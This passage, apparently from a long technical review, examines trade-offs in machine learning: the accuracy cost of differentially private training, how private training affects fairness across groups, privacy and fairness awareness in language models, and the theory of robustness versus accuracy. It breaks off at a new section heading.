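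Other reported values of ε are too low. Most software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, but developers usually calculate ε as if each example had entered each batch independently, which gives a lower value. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) analysed one shuffled pass through the data with M updates. They proved that unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), an attacker can do much better than guessing. For 10,000 updates, the threshold is 0.23. Below it, some attacker can keep both the false alarm rate and the miss rate at about 27% or less, compared with 50% for guessing. For a million updates, the threshold is still 0.19. Ertan and van Dijk attribute this limit to the standard assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, not to DP-SGD itself. An attacker who sees only the finished model may learn much less.

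### When accuracy requires memorisation

Some of the accuracy loss would remain under any private training method. Vitaly Feldman showed why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many datasets have a long tail of rare subtypes, such as an unusual breed of dog or an uncommon way of writing a digit, and some of these appear only once in the training data. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label, a model can classify later cases of that subtype correctly only by memorising that example.

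Differential privacy limits such memorisation directly. By definition, the probability that the model gives an example its recorded label is at most e^ε times what it would be if the model had not trained on that example, plus δ. If there are ten equally likely classes and no other clue, a model that has not seen the example would be right 10% of the time. Training on the example can raise that to at most 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2, while at ε = 8 there is practically no limit.

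Some training examples are one-offs, the only examples of their subtype in the training data. Feldman proved that a learner's error exceeds the best possible by at least τ times the expected number of one-offs it gets wrong, where τ is the average frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. If 10,000 of 50,000 training images are one-offs and τ is 1 in 50,000, a private model with ε = 1 misclassifies at least 73% of the one-offs, or about 7,300 images. It is therefore at least 14.6 percentage points less accurate than a model that memorises them all. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) constructed prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

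These theorems apply only if rare subtypes together make up a substantial share of future cases and other data don't reveal their labels. A private model can still learn a subtype that appears in many people's data or in public data. Some problems have no long tail of rare subtypes. In *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a theoretical task in which a learner must identify a language from samples. They find that errors fall with more data at essentially the same rate with or without privacy. Where there is a long tail, the accuracy loss falls on rare cases and so may affect some social groups more than others.

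Models trained with current methods also fail to learn things that differential privacy allows. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A guarantee that covers single examples still allows a model to learn a fact stated in 60 of them, so the memorisation theorems can't explain this failure. The facts amounted to only 580 sentences per pass, and the noise needed for a given ε shrinks as the dataset grows, so the thresholds may be lower in larger datasets.

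### Private image classification since 2016

The longest record of accuracy under private training is on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Abadi and colleagues reached 73% at ε = 8, but the accuracy lost to privacy depends on the baseline. They took their network's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, from a network trained on a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. Without privacy, a network with these borrowed layers scored 80%, a gap of 7 points. The gap grows to 13 points against the 86% that the same architecture could reach with ordinary training, and to more than 23 against the 96.5% that the best networks of the time reached.

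In 2022, De and colleagues published much better results, which *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses as the benchmark for DP-SGD without public data. De and colleagues also fine-tuned networks privately after ordinary pretraining on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs. Cattan and colleagues then improved most of these results by fine-tuning only the first and last layers.

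| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | CIFAR-100 | not reported | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | none | 56.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| De and colleagues, 2022, all layers | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Cattan and colleagues, 2022, first and last layers | ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 96.4% |

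At ε = 8, the network that De and colleagues trained from scratch was eight percentage points more accurate than the partly pretrained one from 2016. They used larger networks, batches of 4,096 or 16,384, and forms of normalisation that suit private training, and they averaged the parameters over many steps. They also averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies, such as flipped or shifted ones, before clipping. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes only one clipped gradient. Because they made these changes together, comparing their result with the 2016 one can't show how much each change contributed.

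Pretraining made a much larger difference than any of this, adding 38 points at ε = 1. The network learns most of the visual patterns it needs in pretraining, so it has much less to learn from the private data. The choice of layers still mattered on the harder CIFAR-100, where Cattan and colleagues raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 70.3% to 73.7% with a change that takes one line in most software. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reported 83.6% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, again after pretraining on ImageNet.

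Without pretraining, a large accuracy gap remains. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* lists 39.2% as the best result without pretraining at ε = 8, up from 32.4% for De and colleagues. When De and colleagues pretrained on JFT, a much larger image dataset, they reached 84.8% at the far stricter ε = 0.5.

Two recent results are easy to misread. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) describes a method that makes the noise at different steps partly cancel out, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64% to 69.9% at ε = 8. The improvement is real for the network in that study, which scored 84% without privacy. But the 64% baseline is 17 points below what De and colleagues had achieved with DP-SGD three years earlier, so neither number is a good guide to how much accuracy must be lost for privacy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*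 reports 82.96% at ε = 1, nearly 27 points above De and colleagues' result. But its method protects the images and not their labels, so the two values of ε describe different guarantees.

Progress on CIFAR-10 may also be a poor guide to progress on more sensitive data. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that progress on CIFAR-10 did not transfer to medical images, and that several successful techniques did not help on some datasets and architectures.

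### Private language models

To measure how scale affects private training, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which predict missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the lowest achievable loss for any combination of computation, data and ε.

The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. For ε between 1 and 10, good private training used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, compared with about 20 in ordinary training. Studies that keep one configuration and vary only ε therefore exaggerate the loss from privacy. In one comparison, a well-chosen configuration matched the best of three fixed ones with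 a fifth of the computation.

But better configurations can't replace data. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations helped little. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a private model with a billion parameters would ideally use data from a billion people at an ε of about 10. These estimates are for predicting missing words and assume each person contributes one sequence of text.

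Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly released language model trained with privacy from the start. Training used an average batch of 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a σ of 0.61, well above the minimum that Ertan and van Dijk derived. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models that Google and OpenAI trained without privacy.

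| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. In return, the team detected no memorisation when they prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

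In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues compared the factual accuracy of the same models. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles, split the text into individual claims, and had another language model check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although its training data probably included the articles and GPT-2's could not have.

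Neither study isolates the effect of privacy exactly. Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe than VaultGemma. Gemma 2, which used the same data as VaultGemma, got 50.3% of its science claims right, but the version in the comparison had twice as many parameters. A cleaner estimate would need a non-private model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe.

Fine-tuning allows a closer comparison because researchers can start from the same model each time. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The test articles on AI mostly covered products and models that appeared after GPT-J's original training.

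| Version of GPT-J | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, private training thus removed most of the gain from fine-tuning. The difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant on these articles, but human raters found a similar pattern. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims, compared with 32% at ε = 16.

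Perplexity, the usual metric, would not have shown this. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better, and on many topics the private models had lower perplexity despite making more false claims. A weak baseline can also hide the conflict. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that privacy and usefulness improved together, with perplexity on general text falling from 180 to about 120 under private training. But the non-private model had nearly memorised its training data, and stopping its training earlier would probably have improved it too. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can be made private without losing usefulness.

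### How public the public data are

The best private results depend on pretraining data that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Web text contains personal information that people never agreed to have used for training, and a model can memorise it before private fine-tuning begins. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. JFT, the pretraining dataset behind the 84.8% result on ImageNet, is an internal Google collection that outsiders can't inspect. These results measure the accuracy lost when training protects only the fine-tuning data, rather than everyone's data.

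Full private pretraining also has limits. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, but a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. If seven copies landed in separate sequences, the guarantee would weaken from ε = 2 to ε = 14 under the standard rule for groups of examples. Information repeated across many websites gets even less protection.

The public data may also resemble the test too closely. ImageNet contains many photographs of the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on it has already learned much of the task. A hospital with unusual scans may have no public dataset that matches them as well. The GPT-J results fit this concern. At ε = 8, fine-tuning still helped slightly on science, where the original training data probably covered many of the concepts, but not on AI products that were new to the model.

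Developers can also use part of the privacy budget to choose public data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the private data, under a privacy guarantee, to decide how much of each public dataset to include in pretraining. On the Enron emails, the choice of mixture mattered more than the amount of private data left for fine-tuning. This method may improve accuracy for unusual data, but it can't help if no public dataset is relevant.

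### Privacy lost in tuning

Developers usually train a model many times with different settings, or hyperparameters, such as the clipping length and the size of each step. They then publish the best model and often report ε for that run alone. But the choice of settings depends on the data, so it can reveal something about them. Papernot and Steinke (2021) demonstrate this in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* with a simple classifier and 40 data points. Adding eight outliers changed which setting gave the best accuracy, so anyone who saw the chosen setting could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

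Making every run private limits this leak but doesn't remove it. Suppose each run has probability p of a poor score, and one person's data can change p by a factor of e^ε. If a developer always makes ten runs and keeps the best, the final score is poor only when all ten are, which has probability p¹⁰. The person's data can change that probability by a factor of e^(10ε), so the guarantee can become ten times weaker.

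Papernot and Steinke show that a developer can avoid most of this by drawing the number of runs at random. A poor final score is then much weaker evidence about anyone's data, because there may have been only one run. If each run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, a suitable distribution makes the whole search 2ε-differentially private, compared with 3ε in an earlier result by Liu and Talwar. In settings that Papernot and Steinke consider realistic, accounting for tuning may double or triple the privacy parameter.

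Such a correction would noticeably lower the CIFAR-10 accuracy at a given ε. If tuning doubled ε, the 81.4% accuracy that De and colleagues reported at ε = 8 would correspond to ε = 16, and the accuracy at a true ε of 8 would be closer to the 73.5% they reported at ε = 4.

Audits suggest that hyperparameter tuning leaks much less than the general theory allows. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated attackers who try to tell whether one example was in the training data, then converted the attackers' error rates into the smallest ε consistent with them. With ε = 4 for each run, the theory allows an ε of up to 6.79 for the whole search. On ordinary training and validation data, the audits found only 1.9 to 2.1, even though the attackers saw every intermediate version of the model and looked for an example designed to be easy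 to detect.

The audited value rose to 4.68 when the training set was otherwise empty and the attacker controlled how the developer chose the best run. Tuning can therefore leak more than a single run's guarantee permits, although Xiang and colleagues consider such a powerful attacker impractical. An audit gives only a lower limit on the leakage, since a better attack might find more. Xiang and colleagues also proved tighter upper bounds for DP-SGD than the general theory provides.

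## Privacy and fairness: results that change with the metric

The clipping and noise in DP-SGD can lower accuracy more for one group than for another. The size of the measured disparity depends on the training settings and on what researchers count as unfair. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes fairness within a private model from the unequal effect of privacy on accuracy. If private training lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% in one group and from 80% to 75% in another, the private model is less accurate for the second group, but privacy has not widened the gap, which was already 10 percentage points. Most researchers study whether privacy widens the gap.

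### Why some groups lose more accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first showed the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They found similar patterns for tweets in African-American English and for rare classes of plants and animals. The tweet task was partly artificial because they had given 90% of the tweets an emoji that hinted at the answer, so that private training would work.

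"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" studied the cause on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The experiment cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training recognised 97% of the 8s. With gradient clipping alone or noise alone, the figure was 93%, but with both, at ε = 6.23, it was 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%.

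A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. The network was worse at recognising 8s, so their gradients were longer. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. The longer gradients let the few 8s have a large influence on training. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 removes that advantage, and the noise added for privacy can then obscure the influence the 8s still have.

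Clipping can also turn the average gradient away from a small group's gradient. Suppose nine examples from a large group each have the gradient (1, 0) and one example from a small group has the gradient (0, 10). The average is (0.9, 1.0), so a training step helps both groups. Clipping each gradient to a length of 1 changes the average to (0.9, 0.1), so the step helps almost only the large group.

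Group size is not the only cause. Reptiles were relatively rare in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's data, but the private model still recognised them well. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* gives a theoretical account in which the size of people's feature values and their distance from the decision boundary also matter. In logistic regression, for example, a person's gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y the label and x the list of features. If the model is equally wrong about two people, the one with larger feature values has the longer gradient, which clipping shortens more.

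Noise can only reverse decisions that were already close to the threshold. Suppose noise shifts predicted probabilities by at most 0.03, and 2% of one group and 6% of another are within 0.03 of the threshold. The groups' approval rates can then change by at most 2 and 6 percentage points, so the gap between them can grow by at most 8. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves a bound on the loss of fairness caused by privacy. The bound holds with high probability and is smaller when the non-private model is confident in its predictions for each group.

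### Settings tuned for ordinary training

*An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the disparity caused by privacy. Those studies usually chose the settings that worked best without privacy, then reused them with DP-SGD. This made the private models much less accurate than they needed to be, so the disparity could have come from poor training rather than privacy.

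The researchers tested this on five tabular datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two based on US census surveys. They searched for the best settings separately for ordinary and private training, and measured the largest gap between any two groups defined by race and sex. On the census income data, retuning made a large difference:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Private, reused settings | Private, retuned |
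|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.882 |
| Demographic parity gap | 42.2 points | 61.1 points | 25.6 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 43.6 points | 85.0 points | 37.6 points |
| Predictive parity gap | 35.5 points | 78.8 points | 40.3 points |

The comparison gave the model with reused settings an advantage. Each private training run during the search had ε = 5, but the researchers also counted the privacy lost in the search, for a total of ε = 27. They then trained the model with reused settings once at ε = 27, which required less noise, and it still did worse than the retuned model. Compared with ordinary training, the retuned private models had smaller demographic parity gaps on all five datasets and smaller equalized odds gaps on four. Gaps in AUC and predictive parity were each smaller on three.

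Some of these improvements are hard to interpret. With reused settings, the private COMPAS model had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing, but its demographic parity gap was 33 points, compared with 51 for the ordinary model. A model that has learned little can look fairer because it hardly distinguishes between people. Very small groups also make the largest gap unreliable. On Adult, the retuned model's equalized odds gap was exactly 80 points in all ten runs, which suggests that the gap depended on a handful of people. The test data included only 60 American Indian women, for example.

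The criticism also applies less to the MNIST experiment than to others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the learning rate that gave their private model its best accuracy and tried several combinations of clipping and noise. The gap between common and rare digits was still at least 20 points at every ε they tested.

### A retest with six datasets and six fairness measures

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) checked whether retuning reliably removes the disparity. They first applied significance tests to the published results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. With reused settings, private training had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets. Retuning removed the effect on the census income data but not on Adult.

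They then ran their own experiments at ε = 5 on six datasets:

- Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset for predicting who passes the US bar exam, comparing men and women
- a census employment dataset, comparing people with and without difficulty seeing
- CelebA, predicting gender from photographs of people with and without glasses
- MNIST, comparing the digit 2 with the digit 8 after removing about 90% of the 8s.

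For each dataset, they compared a tuned ordinary model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with its own tuned settings. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings for private training and trained every model five times. They still chose the best clipping length for the private model that reused the ordinary model's settings, so its results were not just due to a bad clipping length.

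| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / private, reused / private, tuned | Accuracy gap: ordinary / private, reused / private, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6% / 84.9% / 85.3% | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 points |
| COMPAS | 65.3% / 54.6% / 64.8% | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 points |
| Census employment | 83.3% / 83.2% / 83.3% | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 points |
| CelebA | 96.1% / 93.8% / 94.4% | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 points |
| MNIST | 97.8% / 89.8% / 91.9% | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 points |

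With reused settings, private training significantly lowered overall performance on all six datasets, whether measured by accuracy, AUC-ROC (the AUC used above) or AUC-PR, which summarises how precision changes as a model finds more of the true cases. Tuning always recovered some of the loss. On LSAC, for example, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.4% with reused settings and rose to 83.0% with tuning. Private training did not significantly widen the accuracy gap on that dataset.

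The effect on fairness was much less consistent. In the next table, the first three rows use models chosen for the measure in question, and the last three use models chosen for accuracy.

| Gap between groups | Private training widened it on | Tuning removed the harm on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Adult, COMPAS, CelebA, MNIST | COMPAS |
| AUC-ROC | COMPAS, census employment, CelebA, MNIST | COMPAS |
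| AUC-PR | every dataset except Adult | LSAC, COMPAS |
| Demographic parity | Adult, census employment | Adult |
| Equalized odds | Adult, census employment, CelebA | Adult |
| Predictive parity | MNIST | none |

Accuracy and AUC-ROC can disagree because accuracy depends on a threshold, while AUC-ROC depends only on how the model ranks people. If private training lowered every score in one group by 0.1, the ranking within that group would stay the same, and so would its AUC-ROC. But people who had scored between 0.5 and 0.6 would fall below a threshold of 0.5, so the group's accuracy could change.

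For the COMPAS model with reused settings, the accuracy gap between men and women more than doubled, from 4.9 to 11.5 points, but the demographic parity gap fell from 26.4 to 5.0 points and the equalized odds gap from 24.4 to 7.3. The model predicted re-arrest for so few people that it treated men and women almost alike. Because men and women in the data were re-arrested at different rates, its predictions were wrong more often for one sex. Depending on the metric, researchers could conclude from this model that privacy harms fairness or improves it.

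Even the metric used to choose the settings can change the result. On the Adult dataset, private training widened the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps when Demelius and colleagues selected models by accuracy, but not when they selected them by AUC-ROC.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the harm. Across all three ways of choosing models, reused settings significantly worsened fairness in 29 of 65 comparisons. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about three such results. But many of the comparisons used the same models, so the 29 results are not independent.

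The experiments show little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the settings that made private models less accurate also tended to widen the accuracy gap. Demelius and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from tuning for accuracy and fairness together. They recommend tuning private models for performance, since the best private settings had similar accuracy gaps, while settings taken from non-private training gave unpredictable gaps. Tuning leaks some additional information about the data, which their ε of 5 does not account for.

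The disparities that remained after tuning may still be larger than necessary. The search covered only batches of 256 and 512 examples, while the best private image classifiers described earlier used batches of thousands. On MNIST, the tuned private model had a gap of 36 points between the digits 2 and 8. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 model had a gap of 21 points, though it used a different network and a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. Part of the 36-point gap is therefore probably due to imperfect optimisation.

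A change to clipping also helped on some datasets. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method by Esipova and colleagues, shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the earlier example with ten gradients, dividing all of them by 10 changes the average from (0.9, 1.0) to (0.09, 0.10), which preserves its direction. But the step is much shorter, so the same noise disturbs it more. In the retest by Demelius and colleagues, this method reduced the tuned accuracy gap from 36.3 to 25.6 points on MNIST and from 9.3 to 8.0 on CelebA. It made no significant difference to the gap on the other four datasets.

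Privacy protection itself can also be unequal, which none of these measures covers. A guarantee of ε = 10 limits everyone's risk, but one group's actual risk may be much closer to that limit than another's. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) measures this difference with simulated attacks and proposes a version of DP-SGD to reduce it. Making a model fairer can also weaken its privacy, as it did in experiments by Chang and Shokri cited in *How unfair is private learning?* (2022).

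### What theory rules out

Experiments can't show whether better training would eventually remove the conflict, but some theorems address this question. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a classifier sometimes can't satisfy both differential privacy and exact equalized odds, even when the algorithm has data on the whole population. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) describes their result more strongly, as showing that no classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and differential privacy with δ = 0 while being more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

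In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the original proof and proved a more general theorem by a different method. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and it holds even if the fairness requirement is only approximate.

Suppose a differentially private training algorithm with δ = 0 has some chance of producing a classifier h on one dataset. Changing one person's data can reduce that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't become zero. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one person's data at a time, so the algorithm has some chance of producing h on every dataset. If the algorithm guarantees a fair classifier, h must therefore be fair on every dataset.

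But a classifier that gives different people different answers can't be fair on every dataset. Suppose h approves people who earn $40,000 and rejects people who earn $20,000. Suppose also that everyone in group 0 earns $20,000 and nearly all would repay, while everyone in group 1 earns $40,000 and nearly all would default. Then h rejects all of group 0 and approves all of group 1, which violates all three fairness requirements. Only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, avoids this, and it is useless for deciding who gets a loan.

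This theorem depends on ruling out even extremely unlikely failures. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 1 chooses h with probability 0.9 on the real data. On a dataset that differs in 100 people, the privacy guarantee requires only that it choose h with probability at least 0.9 × e^(−100), or about 3 in 10⁴⁴. An unfair result with that probability violates the fairness guarantee but has no practical importance.

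The theorem no longer applies if developers accept a small probability of unfairness. Cummings and colleagues proved that a private learning algorithm can be approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm that also remains useful. Allowing δ to be greater than zero also avoids the theorem, because the probability of choosing h can then fall to zero. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* uses this weaker privacy guarantee in two algorithms for equalized odds. One is a private form of postprocessing that requires each person's group at decision time, while the other enforces fairness during training and doesn't require the group at decision time. Agarwal also suggests requiring fairness only on realistic populations.

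A smaller conflict remains because an algorithm has to measure error rates privately before it can equalise them. A standard way to publish a count with ε = 1 adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. This noise shifts the estimated true positive rate by about 2.8 percentage points in a group with 50 truly positive members, but by only 0.03 points in a group with 5,000. Collecting more data on the small group would reduce this part of the conflict.

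Rare cases limit a private model's accuracy in a way that better training can't fix. In the earlier ten-class example of Feldman's result, a private model with ε = 1 gets at least 73% of one-off cases wrong. If these cases make up 2% of one group's future cases and 10% of another's, the private model loses at least 1.5 points of accuracy in the first group and 7.3 in the second, compared with a model that memorises them all. *How unfair is private learning?* also links the conflict between privacy and fairness to the size and frequency of subpopulations, and its results apply to any type of model.

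### Privacy awareness in language models

Researchers have also reported a conflict between "fairness" and "privacy" in language models, but they use both words differently. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) define privacy awareness as the share of privacy-related questions that a model handles appropriately, for example by refusing to disclose someone's social security number. Fairness awareness is the corresponding share for questions that invite discriminatory answers. They took the questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and used another language model, MD-Judge, to classify each answer as appropriate or not.

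They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples of good answers to privacy questions. Privacy awareness rose in all three and fairness awareness fell. They then added 1,000 examples of good answers to fairness questions and included a fourth model, Llama2-7B. The table gives results for two of the models when fine-tuning changed all their weights:

| Version | Qwen2-7B: fairness / privacy | Llama2-7B: fairness / privacy |
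|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% / 74.1% | 73.9% / 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned on privacy examples | 36.5% / 82.7% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of examples | 54.2% / 79.0% | 54.8% / 67.6% |
| Shared weights removed | 75.0% / 84.5% | 77.5% / 84.3% |

The last row shows SPIN, a method that requires no further training. It estimates how much each weight contributes to good answers on fairness and on privacy. It then selects the most important weights for each and sets those that appear in both sets to zero, except for any that matter for general ability. Qian and colleagues call these weights "neurons". In each of Mistral-7B's feed-forward blocks, SPIN removes only about 30 weights out of 59 million.

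The researchers report that Qwen2-7B's fairness awareness rose by 12.2% and its privacy awareness by 14.0%, relative increases equal to about 8 and 10 percentage points. Both scores also rose in the other three models, and scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The original models therefore had room to improve in both kinds of awareness at once.

Qian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pulls the shared weights in conflicting directions. But the results also fit a simpler explanation: fine-tuning on a small dataset weakened the caution the models had already learned. Fairness awareness fell even when half of the examples taught fairness, and in Llama2-7B the privacy and fairness scores both fell. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on privacy examples also reduced its score for handling toxic content from 67.2% to 45.0%, so the damage was not specific to fairness. Fine-tuning the same models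 on unrelated text would help distinguish the two explanations.

High scores may also reflect caution more than understanding. After SPIN, Qwen2-7B said things like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. When a user asked why their grandmother was so incompetent, the original model invented a history of dementia and failed the test, and the modified model declined to answer and passed. Other changes were real improvements. When asked whether women are less intelligent than men, the modified model replied that no scientific evidence supports the claim. But because the test contains only sensitive questions, a model that refused everything could score close to 100% on both measures. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no reliable way to tell whether a good answer comes from mere sensitivity to certain topics or from a deeper understanding of them.

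The original models' scores may also depend on how the researchers presented the questions. In one published example, Qwen2-7B continued the user's question and then repeated the same sentence several times, as a model does when it completes a text instead of replying. The evidence comes from one benchmark, one judge and open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. A convincing replication would use newer models, a different judge and harmless questions about the same topics.

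Even a successful replication would not be evidence about differential privacy, which is a property of the training process. Qian and colleagues note that privacy awareness concerns how a finished model answers requests. A model can refuse every request for personal details, yet someone could still use the probabilities it assigns to words to tell whether a certain document was in its training data. A model trained with a strong differential privacy guarantee may also help a user find a stranger's address.

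## Resistance to adversarial inputs and accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers also trick chat models with altered text, but the older dispute over whether resisting attacks must lower accuracy is about images. One proof shows that the trade-off can be unavoidable, and another shows that accuracy and resistance are compatible whenever the classes lie far enough apart. Both proofs are correct, so the dispute is about which one describes real photographs.

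A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them. An attacker is usually allowed to change each number by at most ε. In this section, ε is the size of a perturbation and is unrelated to privacy. For CIFAR-10, it is normally 8/255 (about 0.031). A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label to every version the attacker could make. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier is robust, and standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Researchers can't check every version, so they run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This method can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. The main defence is adversarial training, which uses an attack to alter the training images at each step and trains the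 model on the altered images.

### A task with an unavoidable conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which each case is labeled +1 or −1. One reliable feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

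In an example with 10,000 weak features, each feature has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and points to the right label only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the right label 99.9% of the time, and the most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on it. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 barely affects the reliable feature, while the weak features' mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

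A classifier that combines the two kinds of evidence can't escape the problem. In unaltered data, the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree in about 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. Under attack they disagree in about 95% of cases, and the reliable one is right. The classifier sees the same inputs in both situations, so it has to settle on one policy for disagreements. Ignoring the 0.1% of chance errors, the results are:

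| Share of disagreements in which the classifier trusts the reliable feature | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the reliable feature predicts the label correctly with probability p, no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed p/(1 − p) times its standard error rate. For p = 0.95, that factor is 19. More data or better training can't remove this limit, which holds even when the distribution is known exactly. The trade-off is therefore real, though in this task giving up five points of standard accuracy raises robust accuracy by 95 points.

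Experiments at the time seemed to fit a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when training images were scarce, but lowered it on full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones.

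### The argument from separated classes

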